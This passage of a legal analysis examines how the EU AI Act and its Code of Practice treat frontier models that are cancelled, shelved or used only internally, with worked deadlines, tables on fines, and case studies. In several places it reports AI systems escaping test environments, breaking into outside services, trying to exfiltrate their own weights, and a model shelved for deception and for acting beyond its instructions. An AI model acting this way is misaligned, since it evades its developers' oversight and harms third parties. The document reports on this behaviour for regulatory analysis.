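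Because the Code is voluntary, a signatory that misses one of its deadlines has not automatically broken the Act. A signatory could also argue that its commitments for a model end if cancelling the model takes the company outside the Act. Under the plan-based reading, cancelling probably does. That argument is weakest for the security commitment, because the Code specifies separately when that commitment ends.

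Suppose the company in the dated example has signed the chapter and sends its notice on the last lawful day, Monday 25 January 2027.

### From the notice to the decision to stop

The first document due after the notice is the Framework, which describes how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks across all its models. Under Measure 1.1, the company must confirm the Framework within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before release. Confirming it means completing the company's own approval process. Under Measure 1.4, the company then has five business days to give the AI Office access to the unredacted text. In the example, the company must confirm the Framework by 22 February, the day training starts. If it confirms the Framework that day, it must give the AI Office access by 1 March.

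A company that already sells frontier models will usually have a Framework, which sets out levels of risk, called tiers, and the safeguards the company would need at each tier. The Framework does not have to describe the planned model. The company can probably meet the deadline by checking that the existing text still suits the new model, in which case the AI Office receives nothing new.

During training, Measure 1.2 calls for "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at points the company chooses and justifies in its Framework. It might test the model at 5 × 10^24, 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. In the example, it would then have run one set of tests by 2 March and two by 22 March. The AI Office can see from the Framework when the tests should happen, but the company does not have to send it the results.

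Before release, a signatory must also complete a full risk assessment, which is far more demanding than the lighter tests. Independent outside evaluators normally have to take part, and Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says this process is for major deployment decisions, such as releasing a new model in the EU. A company that cancels early may never reach it. However, if results from the lighter tests are worrying, under Measure 1.2 the company must test more thoroughly or carry out the full assessment while the model is still in development.

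Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. It must apply the criteria in its Framework and include a safety margin for problems such as tests that fail to reveal everything the model can do. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory must address them before continuing. The listed responses include not making the model available, as well as adding safeguards and then reassessing the risks.

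Measure 4.2 still applies if a company drops a release but lets its own engineers use the model, because the glossary defines "use" as use "by the Signatory or other actors". Suppose tests at 10^25 FLOP show that the model can break into well-defended computer networks, and the company cancels the launch but gives the model to its research team. The company still has to judge the risks of that internal use acceptable. If it stops all work on the model and nobody uses it, Measure 4.2 requires nothing more.

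The three cancellation dates from the earlier example lead to different results:

| | Cancels on 1 February, before training | Cancels on 2 March, at 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP | Cancels on 22 March, at 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Not yet due | Already due | Already due |
| Lighter evaluations | None | Those due by then | Those due by then |
| Security for the weights | No weights exist | Doubtful, as the model is below the threshold | Until the company deletes or publishes them, with one exception |
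| Model Report | Not due | Not due | Not due |

The Code does not state whether a company that cancels on 1 February still has to confirm a Framework by 22 February. The deadline runs from the notice, which the company has already sent. But the Code also says that every measure should be interpreted in light of its purpose, and a company with no other model in the systemic-risk category would have nothing to apply a Framework to. It could reasonably stop work on the Framework. A company with other models in that category needs a Framework anyway.

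The security entry for 2 March is doubtful because the glossary defines "model" as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. Training has used 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP so far, which is too little for the law to presume systemic risk. The Commission could reply that risk duties begin with the large pre-training run. The company would be wise to protect the weights either way, since it may want to resume training.

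### The report and records that depend on release

The AI Office would learn most about a dropped model from the Model Report. It contains the evaluation results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, a description of the safeguards, and any available reports from outside evaluators. Under Measure 7.7, the company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time it places the model on the market, which is 1 September in the example. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report and take up to 15 more business days, until 22 September, to send the full one.

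A model that never reaches the market has no reporting deadline, so the company does not have to send its results unprompted. It also does not have to explain why it dropped the model. Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification for the decision to proceed, but the Code has no equivalent for a decision to stop. The company does not have to inform the public either, because Measure 10.2 provides only for publishing summaries of Frameworks and Model Reports.

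Under Measure 10.1, a signatory that drops a model still has to document the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards, and keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment, so that it can provide all this if the AI Office asks. Until then, it can leave the records of decisions in separate emails and meeting notes. Cancelling a model because of its test results would clearly be a key decision, but cancelling it because customers had lost interest probably would not, since that is not part of the risk assessment.

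The company must keep the documentation on architecture, evaluations and safeguards for "at least 10 years after the model has been placed on the market". For a dropped model, that period never starts. It seems better to read Measure 10.1 as requiring the company to keep the records at least while it still has the model, because letting it delete them on the day it cancels would defeat the purpose of having them available on request. After that, the Code sets no minimum. A company that wants to be able to defend its decision should set its own period, and ten years from cancellation would be the obvious choice.

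### Security for weights that the company keeps

Commitment 6, on security, applies even if a model is never released. Signatories must protect the model until they securely delete its weights or make them publicly available for download. A signatory that stores a dropped model and stops protecting it is therefore not following the Code, even if nobody has used the model for years.

The company sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders and outside groups without state backing. The glossary describes such a group as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. An appendix then lists protective measures, several of which matter especially for a model in storage:

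- a register of every device and location that holds the weights
- encryption of the weights in storage and in transit
- a check at least every six months on which people and software have access
- background checks on staff who could obtain the weights

The company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. A shelved model should be cheaper to protect than one in daily use, since the company can take it off its main network and withdraw almost everyone's access. Deleting the weights ends the commitment, but the company has to find every copy, including checkpoints saved partway through training, and the register helps it do that.

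A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download. This is presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. Many half-trained models should qualify, and a stronger model may qualify later if someone publishes the weights of a better one.

The exception is harder to apply to a specialised model. A dropped model might be worse than the best downloadable model at mathematics and writing but better at finding software flaws, and the Code does not state whether it has to be inferior in every respect. Since the commitment exists to contain systemic risk, the company should compare the capabilities that create that risk, and a model with unusually strong hacking skills should stay protected.

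### Serious incidents involving an unreleased model

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Recital 115 covers incidents caused by a model's development as well as by its use. Under Commitment 9 of the Code, signatories commit to doing this throughout the model's lifecycle, so they must also address incidents that occur before the model goes on sale.

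The Act's phrase "without undue delay" sets no number of days. Measure 9.3 gives signatories these deadlines for a first report, counted from when they become aware that their model was involved:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
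| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The company sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Suppose the company cancels the model on 22 March and keeps the weights. On Wednesday 5 May, its security team finds that someone copied the weights in April. The first report is due by Monday 10 May and has to identify the model and describe the chain of events and the company's response, so the AI Office would learn about the dropped model from the report of the theft.

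A company that has not signed the Code could argue that theft of a model's weights is not a serious incident under the Act. Article 3(49) defines the term as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that leads to death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Stolen weights may not have caused any of these yet, although the loss of an expensive model might itself count as serious harm to property. A signatory would have a weaker argument, because Measure 9.3 expressly covers theft of the weights.

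The word "system" also matters for incidents during training. Engineers who connect a model to tools and a network to test it as an agent have built an AI system. If that system damages another company's servers during a test, the damage can be a serious incident even if the model is months from release.

Signatories have to keep incident records for at least five years from the date of the record or the incident, whichever is later. Unlike the ten-year period, this one can be applied to a dropped model. Samwald and colleagues warn that information about the lead-up to an incident is often dispersed and may be lost before the company learns of the incident. Loss is more likely after a cancellation, when the team moves to other projects and its storage is cleared. The company should therefore save the logs from agent tests before closing the project.

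### What a later Model Report may reveal

A company that drops one model usually goes on to release another, and the report on the second may contain information about the first. Under Measure 7.1, the company must describe how the new model differs from others it has "made available on the market", so it does not have to compare the new model with a dropped one. But the company must also describe how it developed the new model, including the training method and data. If the dropped model generated much of the training data, an accurate description should mention that.

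If the company revives the dropped model by training its weights further, Measure 7.3 calls for "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", which would include tests from before the cancellation if they are still relevant to the finished model. A company that starts from scratch can leave out the old results unless they help explain the new model's risks.

The AI Office may also already know about the planned model from an earlier Model Report. Each report includes a high-level description of how the company's more advanced models may differ from its current ones. A report on an existing product could therefore mention that the next model may have stronger hacking skills, and the company could later drop that model. Under the Code, such information is subject to change, and the company does not have to correct it immediately.

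An incident with a dropped model can also require the company to update its report on a model it sells. Measure 7.6 requires the company to update a Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or near miss involving "a similar model". The glossary defines similar models by their capabilities, their tendencies, and the tools and access they have, and lets the company rely on private information to identify them. A similar model does not have to be on the market. If a dropped model tried to copy its own weights out of a test environment and a monitor stopped it, the company may have to reassess a model it sells that has much the same abilities, and explain in the report's change log why it did so.

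Shelving one version of a model that a company already sells hides much less from the AI Office than shelving a separately trained model. The glossary counts all versions that together create a model's systemic risk, including the most advanced ones and those with few or no safeguards. In the earlier example, a company sells a chatbot and shelves a version built to find software flaws. The shelved version may be the most advanced at hacking, so its test results are relevant to the risks of the model as a whole and probably belong in the chatbot's Model Report. If the company's engineers keep using the shelved version, Measure 7.1 also requires the report to describe it.

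Cancelling a model can also bring back a duty that its planned release had removed. Signatories normally update the report on their most capable released models every six months, but they can skip an update if they will release a more capable model in less than a month. If a company skips an update for that reason and then cancels the new model, the exemption no longer applies. The Code gives no new deadline for the skipped update, but the company should complete it promptly.

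Signatories have one reason to report a dropped model voluntarily. The Code lets them do less testing on a model that is no more capable or risky than a "safe reference model", which can be one of their own. If that reference model was not on the market before the Code came out, the company must have completed the full risk assessment for it, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a Model Report. A company that drops a finished model for commercial reasons could meet those conditions and save work on a smaller successor, but a model dropped as too dangerous would not qualify.

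The AI Office may also learn of a dropped model through the company's Framework. The Framework includes an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier reached by "any of their existing models", which covers unreleased models. If a dropped model was the first to reach a new tier, the company has to revise its estimate, and the AI Office could infer from the revision that such a model exists.

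### What the earlier drafts would have required

The drafters considered much fuller reporting on unreleased models. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), the first draft, from November 2024, called for a safety report on each model with systemic risk. Each report would set conditions for proceeding or not proceeding with development, and companies would base their decisions on it. DLA Piper's summary does not limit the reports to models that reached the market.

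The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) limited the Model Report to models that a signatory places on the EU market. It made the report due at release because providers had worried that sending it earlier might imply that they needed approval to release a model. The draft also dropped a requirement that the report match the one the company used for internal decisions. Some respondents had argued that the requirement would lead legal departments to demand strict approval before staff could research systemic risks.

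The second draft also let signatories withhold the Article 52 notice if they had "strong reason to believe" that they would not put the model on the EU market. The drafters explained that companies train some models only for internal purposes or as experiments. This exception fits the plan-based reading of Article 52, but a draft by independent experts carries little weight in interpreting the Act.

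The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) came closest to a reporting duty for models that are never released. Within four weeks of the notice, a signatory would have sent the AI Office an assessment of whether its Framework was adequate for the planned model. It would have included:

- a general description of how the company intended to develop the model, including with the help of other AI models
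- forecasts of the model's capabilities and risk tier
- the risk analysis results available so far
- plans for further tests and safeguards
- the risks that could arise during development itself

In the example, the company would have owed this assessment by 22 February, so the AI Office would already have had a substantial file on the model if the company had cancelled it in March. If significant risks arose during development, such as AI making the company's own researchers five times as productive, the company would also have had to send updates at set milestones while the model was unreleased. These updates would have been required only if something material had changed and the company had not completed an assessment in the previous 12 weeks.

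In the same draft, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues stated that signatories need not notify the AI Office of models that they will not place on the EU market. But they asked signatories to "consider notifying" if they put such a model into significant internal use or used it only to develop another model for sale. This request would have given the AI Office a recognised way to hear about unreleased models, though signatories would have had no firm duty to report them.

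The final chapter omits both the early assessment and the request about internal use. The final text does not explain the cuts, but they may be a response to complaints described in the third draft. Many stakeholders, especially providers, had said that the assessments in the second draft created too much paperwork for too little benefit, and the drafters expected to streamline them further. The final chapter also has no separate measure on the Article 52 notice, so the cuts do not show that the drafters had changed their minds about which models companies must notify.

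Incident duties, by contrast, became stricter. In the second draft, signatories had to keep incident records for 12 months. The third draft raised this to 36 months after several stakeholders called 12 months too short, and the final text raised it to five years. As a result, the AI Office should hear about a dropped model that causes serious harm, but probably not about one whose developer discovers the danger before such harm occurs.

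### The arguments for disclosure and for confidentiality

The clearest disagreement in the consultation record is over external testing. According to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, some stakeholders strongly emphasised mandatory external testing before deployment, while providers feared that it would amount to a system of prior approval. A similar disagreement arose over publication. Under the second draft, signatories would have published at least their Frameworks and Model Reports, or similar documents, with sensitive parts removed. The final chapter calls for published summaries only where they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

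The best argument for disclosing dropped models is that the reasons for dropping them may matter to others. If a developer abandons a model because it gives useful help with biological weapons, competitors using similar methods and amounts of computation may soon build a model with the same ability. The AI Office could prepare for that if it knew why the model was dropped. Under the present rules, it may get nothing about a model that the developer considers too dangerous to sell, although it gets a detailed safety case for models that developers consider acceptable.

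Companies have good reasons to resist publication. A description of what a dangerous model can do may help people who want to build one, and competitors may learn from a failed project which methods to avoid. These reasons are weaker for confidential reports to the AI Office, because Article 78 of the Act protects the information in them. Even with confidentiality, though, some companies might test less before cancelling a model if they had to send every alarming result to a regulator.

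That concern is a good reason not to demand all of a company's internal papers. It is a weaker reason not to require the company to report, briefly and in confidence, that it has dropped a notified model, whether safety was a reason, and which risk tier the model had reached. The company would already have most of this information. This requirement would also do little to make release more attractive, since a company that releases the model has to send a full Model Report.

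### Who has signed, and what other companies must show

The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta had announced that it would not sign the Code. Companies can join later, so the Commission's current list is a more reliable source for a particular developer's position in late 2026. Signatories do not necessarily have frontier models. The Commission describes the Safety and Security chapter as relevant only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models.

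Companies that have not signed the Code can comply by other methods, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes. They therefore have no four-week deadline for a Framework, no prescribed Model Report and no fixed number of days for reporting an incident. But Article 55 still applies to them directly if they are providers under the Act.

A non-signatory that drops a model would need evidence that it met its duties under Article 55 while the project was running. Dated test results, a written standard for acceptable risk, a record of who decided to stop and why, and access logs for the weights would provide most of that evidence. After an incident, the company has to persuade the Commission that it reported without undue delay. The deadlines in Measure 9.3 do not bind it, but if it took three weeks to report stolen weights, it would have to explain why it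 needed so much longer than the five days signatories get.

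## How the Commission can learn of an unreported model and what it can do

If a developer decides it does not have to notify the Commission about a model, the Commission has to learn of it from someone else. It has few staff to look for unreported models itself. Shortly before the AI Office's full powers took effect in August 2026, the news service Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Once the Commission knows about a model, it has broad powers, but it can use most of them only against a "provider".

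### Who could reveal a model that no outsider has used

The Commission is most likely to learn of an unreported model from the developer's own staff. Engineers know how long a training run lasted, and finance staff know how much computing power the company reserved. Mätzler reports that the AI Office launched a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for downstream companies when enforcement began. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower law, Directive (EU) 2019/1937, to breaches of the Act. That directive protects people from retaliation if they had reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true and that the directive covered it. An engineer should therefore be able to report an unreleased model without first working out whether the duty to notify covers it. But the directive works through member states' national laws, so it helps an engineer in Dublin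 far more than one in California.

Under Article 90, a scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the panel's 60 experts in June. Most of them work in academia and none has a right to enter a company's data centre, so they are better placed to interpret evidence of a hidden model than to find it. For example, they might notice a research paper with test scores that no released model can reach, and explain to the AI Office what the scores imply.

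Complaints from downstream companies, which build products on other companies' models, are the least useful source of information about unreported models. Article 89 gives these companies the right to submit a reasoned complaint about a model's provider, but they mostly know only about models they can use. A company that had early access to a cancelled model could describe it, but by giving that access the developer may already have placed the model on the market. A firm hacked by an unreleased model is more likely to complain. It would have logs of the attack but might not be able to tell which model was responsible.

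Signatories' documents, mainly the forecasts and incident reports that the Code requires, can also point to an unreleased model, but this depends on companies reporting what they should. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a report required by the Act about a May 2026 incident in which its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

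Companies sometimes reveal such models themselves. Andrš learned of the internal research model involved in the Hugging Face break-in from an OpenAI technical report. Without the break-in, OpenAI would have had little reason to mention the model.

Chip purchases show only what a company could train. A cluster of 20,000 chips like the one in the dated example can perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations in a year at 40% utilisation. That is enough to train one model at 25 times the threshold, or about 25 models that barely reach it. The company could also train no models and use the cluster all year to answer chatbot users' questions. Records of individual training runs would show how the company used the cluster, but the company or its cloud supplier holds them.

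In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), The Future Society, Pour Demain and other civil-society groups object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results. Verifying compute would matter most for unreleased models, because the AI Office can at least try out a released model itself.

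### Designating a model without a notice

If the Commission learns of a model from one of these sources, its first option is to designate it as a model with systemic risk. The last sentence of Article 52(1) allows this when the Commission "becomes aware" of such a model without having received a notice. Because that sentence mentions neither a provider nor the market, this power covers an unreleased model more easily than the Commission's other powers do.

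The European Commission describes the power more narrowly in its Guidelines, as a response to a provider that failed to notify "in breach of its obligation". On that description, the Commission could not use the power against a developer that had no duty to notify.

Under Article 52(4), the Commission can also designate a model as presenting systemic risk, even if the provider has not breached the Act. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, using the criteria in Annex XIII. Some of these criteria count business customers and end users, which an unreleased model does not have, but others, such as training compute and performance in tests, still apply.

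The Commission's choice of route affects when the duties begin. Suppose the company in the dated example sends no notice, its model crosses the threshold on 8 March 2027, and the Commission designates the model on 1 October. Under Article 52(1), the company's duties date from 8 March, so it is already almost seven months behind with its risk assessment. Under Article 52(4), its duties date from the day the Commission informs the company.

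Neither route turns a developer into a provider. Articles 53 and 55 bind only providers, so designating a model creates no duties for a developer that is not one. Designation would still have some value if the company later decided to release the model in the EU, because the Commission would not have to argue about how to classify it.

### Asking questions

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for documents and other information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The Commission's position is much stronger if the company already sells another model in the EU, because the company is then certainly a provider. The Commission can plausibly argue that it cannot check compliance with Article 52 without knowing which other models the company has trained. The company could reply that a request must concern the model that makes it a provider. No court has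 ruled on this, but the Commission's argument seems better, since the duty to notify would be almost impossible to enforce if the Commission could ask only about models it already knew about.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider for supplying incorrect information, even if the provider broke no other rule. Suppose the Commission asks a company that sells a chatbot in the EU to list every model it has trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the company leaves out one that it shelved. The Commission might fine the company for that answer even if a court later found that the company never had to notify the Commission of the shelved model. If the company thinks the question goes too far, it should object openly.

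A company with nothing on the EU market is in a stronger position because it can answer that it is not a provider. The Commission then has to prove that the company is a provider before fining it for refusing to cooperate.

### Testing the model

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model, either to check compliance when the answers to its questions are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, sets out the details.

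The Commission can test a model that has never been released. It can request access to the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, including every level of access that the provider's employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging so that the provider cannot see what the evaluators are trying. For a shelved model, the Commission could set minimum speeds that would oblige the provider to load the model back onto working hardware. The Commission cannot test a model if the provider has deleted every copy.

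The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It has to consider any contracts they had with the provider or other providers over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert who is not independent, but it cannot veto the appointment.

The fact that a company sells other models helps the Commission less when it seeks access to an unreleased model than when it asks the company questions. The regulation requires "the provider of such a model" to give access, meaning the provider of the model under evaluation. A company that sells a chatbot and keeps a separately trained coding model in-house is the chatbot's provider but may not be the coding model's. If both came from the same large pre-training run, the Commission has a much easier case, because it regards them as one model that is already on the market.

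Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how these powers apply to models still in testing, because the Act is product legislation built around concepts such as "placing on the market". The Commission repeated to Soares its view that a provider's risk duties start with the large pre-training run. That view does not settle whether a developer that does not plan to release its model is a provider.

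### Ordering changes and blocking a release

Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider reduce a model's risks, restrict its availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model has little effect if it was never available. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that even with a released model, a provider can say it has shut that model down and is using a different one.

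Measures to reduce risk are more useful for an unreleased model. The Commission might ask the company to protect the weights better, or to adopt a restriction that Pandit suggests and cut off internet access during tests until it has fixed a security problem. But a company that is not a provider of that model could refuse, as it could refuse an evaluation.

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases before it opens formal proceedings, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must make a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act.

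This power slightly supports the view that a company can be a provider before release. Otherwise, the Commission could act against a newcomer's dangerous first model only after its release. However, "made available" could also refer to further sales of a model already on the market, and an implementing regulation cannot widen the Act. A company might also challenge the power itself, because the Commission adopted the regulation to set out detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards, and an order blocking a product launch arguably goes beyond procedure.

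### Working out the fine

The Commission can fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" breaks the relevant rules. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
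| None | €0 | €15 million |
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion |

The maximum fine depends on the whole company's turnover, so it is no lower for a shelved model that earns nothing. Which year's turnover is used can matter a lot for a fast-growing developer. If its turnover was €10 billion in the year before it missed the deadline and €40 billion in the year before the Commission's decision, the maximum is €300 million using the first year or €1.2 billion using the second. The higher figure is more likely, since EU competition law uses turnover from the year before the decision.

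A fine for a missing notice would probably be far below the maximum, because the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The Commission may also reduce a fine for a company that has implemented its commitments under the Code, but that should help less with a missing notice, which the Code does not cover. A memo written before the training run that explains why the company thought it owed no notice would help the company argue that it was not negligent.

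All of this applies only if the developer was a provider when it failed to notify, which depends on the disputed reading of Article 52. Even if the developer has other models on the market, the Commission still has to show that the developer owed a notice for this one.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The reply can be no longer than 50 pages, plus annexes. The company can challenge the final decision in court, and the judges would probably have to decide what "provider" means.

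The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of the breach if the breach continues over time. Suppose the company in the dated example never sends its notice and deletes the model on 22 March 2027. The breach ends by that day at the latest, so the Commission has until March 2032. If it sends the company a request for information in 2030, the five years start again, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years, which would end in March 2037. If the company keeps the model instead, the Commission could argue that the breach is continuing and the five years have not begun.

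Companies that missed the first deadline, in August 2025, also risk fines. The European Commission announced in its Guidelines that from 2 August 2026 it would use fines against providers still not fully compliant on that date.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarises answers in which the AI Office says it has relied mainly on technical compliance dialogues with companies. The office expects these dialogues to intensify after August 2026, and expects to use its formal powers when they are not enough.

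The Commission's first formal requests for information, on 24 August, followed this approach. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that, according to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Euractiv reports that if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine.

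The first cases to test the Act's reach concern models that escaped from tests. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Citing a Euronews report, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

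Lawyers quoted in October doubted that the Act covers these incidents, because they happened during testing and the Act exempts research. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who suggest that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU, so the Commission can at least argue that poor containment in the laboratory shows weaknesses in how they manage risk generally. That argument would be harder to make against a company that had released nothing.

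Formal proceedings against the two companies could begin in December 2026 or January 2027, according to the Bloomberg report that Stanciuc cites. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, so neither case had reached the stage of a fine by 6 December. The questions reported so far concern security, incidents and copyright, not missing notices, so even a fine might not clarify who has to notify the Commission of an unreleased model.

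### What the public can see

Article 52(6) sets no deadline for publishing the list of models with systemic risk and does not limit the list to models on the market. The Commission would often have good grounds for leaving out an unreleased model, because the existence of an unannounced model may be a trade secret. A model's absence from the list therefore does not prove that its developer never notified the Commission.

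The Commission has also been reluctant to discuss individual models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 it declined to tell journalists which versions were available in the EU. That information would help outsiders work out which models a company had not released.

Article 78 requires the Commission to protect confidential business information, intellectual property and public security when it supervises providers. This protection should cover the compute estimate in a notice, which can reveal the size of a company's next model. Members of the scientific panel have also signed declarations of confidentiality, so an alert about an unreleased model would not normally become public.

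Confidentiality protection is weaker once the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. The Commission can require a company to identify the business secrets in its documents and justify treating them as secret. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the documents as not confidential. It can also disclose a secret if there is an overriding interest in disclosure, after giving the company a week to object.

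These rules also affect whistleblowers. After the Commission sends its preliminary findings, the accused company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see every document in the file unredacted, although they may not share the contents with the company. The Commission can withhold a document only in exceptional circumstances, if disclosure would harm the person who supplied it more than it would help the defence. An engineer who sends the AI Office an internal memo about a secret training run therefore has reason to remove anything that shows who had access to that copy.

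## The rules applied to models that were withheld, restricted or abandoned

Because the Commission keeps notices confidential, outsiders have to judge cases from news reports and what developers publish, mainly launch announcements and system cards (reports on how a company trained and tested a model). These sources rarely include a model's training compute or identify its pre-training run. In most of the cases below, whether the developer had to notify the Commission depends on a fact that only the developer, and perhaps the AI Office, knows.

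### GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelled after safety tests

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), observers had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, launched earlier in September, especially at working without human help.

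The two models may come from the same large pre-training run, which would make GPT-6.1 Astra a version of a model already on sale. The names suggest this, and so does OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 2026), which reports safety tests of another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra. But the addendum is weak evidence, since a company might publish one simply because two models have the same safeguards.

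The dates are also inconclusive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, 25 days before the cancellation. That is very little time to train and test a frontier model from scratch, but OpenAI could have started a separate run months earlier.

GPT-6 Astra itself is almost certainly on the EU market. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised access to all subscribers on four ChatGPT plans, and through its API and Amazon's cloud service. The model also very likely took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, since OpenAI calls it the world's most intelligent and Epoch AI already put Grok-3 far above that figure in 2025.

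If GPT-6.1 Astra came from the same run as GPT-6 Astra, its total includes all the computation the two models share. If it came from a separate run, its total is less certain and could be below the threshold if OpenAI trained a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The table assumes that the total is above the threshold and that the October launch would have included the EU.

| Reading of Article 52 | Same run as GPT-6 Astra | Separate run |
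|---|---|---|
| Release-only | One notice, due two weeks after GPT-6 Astra reached the EU market | No notice for GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Plan-based | One notice, due two weeks after OpenAI knew the run would cross the threshold | A second notice, due two weeks after OpenAI knew the second run would cross the threshold |
| Universal | The same as under the plan-based reading | The same as under the plan-based reading |

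The plan-based and universal readings give the same result here because OpenAI intended to release the model. That intention also makes the plan-based reading easier to apply than in most cases, since the Commission would not have to search company files for evidence of a planned launch.

If the models share a training run, the test findings about deception are relevant to the risks of GPT-6 Astra as a whole and probably belong in its Model Report. If GPT-6.1 Astra is a separate model, OpenAI has to keep the documentation and protect the weights, but it doesn't have to send the AI Office a report.

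OpenAI's staff may still be using the model. Jain said that OpenAI wants development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it to users", which doesn't settle whether they are. They probably used it before the cancellation, as OpenAI later did with its GPT-6.2 models, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

If GPT-6.1 Astra is a separate model and engineers in an EU office use it, OpenAI, like the company with engineers in Dublin, should assume that it has placed the model on the market. If only staff in California use it, the model is probably outside the Act, but California's Senate Bill 53, as Pistillo notes, requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from "internal use" of their frontier models. The EU Act has no equally explicit provision.

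OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as a new frontier model. If OpenAI made it by training GPT-6.1 Astra further, the shelved model is an earlier stage of one now on sale, and its test results may belong in the later model's report. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-6.2 Astra as its "first externally released model" to meet the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. The word "externally" does not rule out an unreleased model having met the threshold earlier.

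The AI Office could resolve most of this by asking OpenAI which pre-training run produced GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Claude Mythos Preview, restricted to selected organisations

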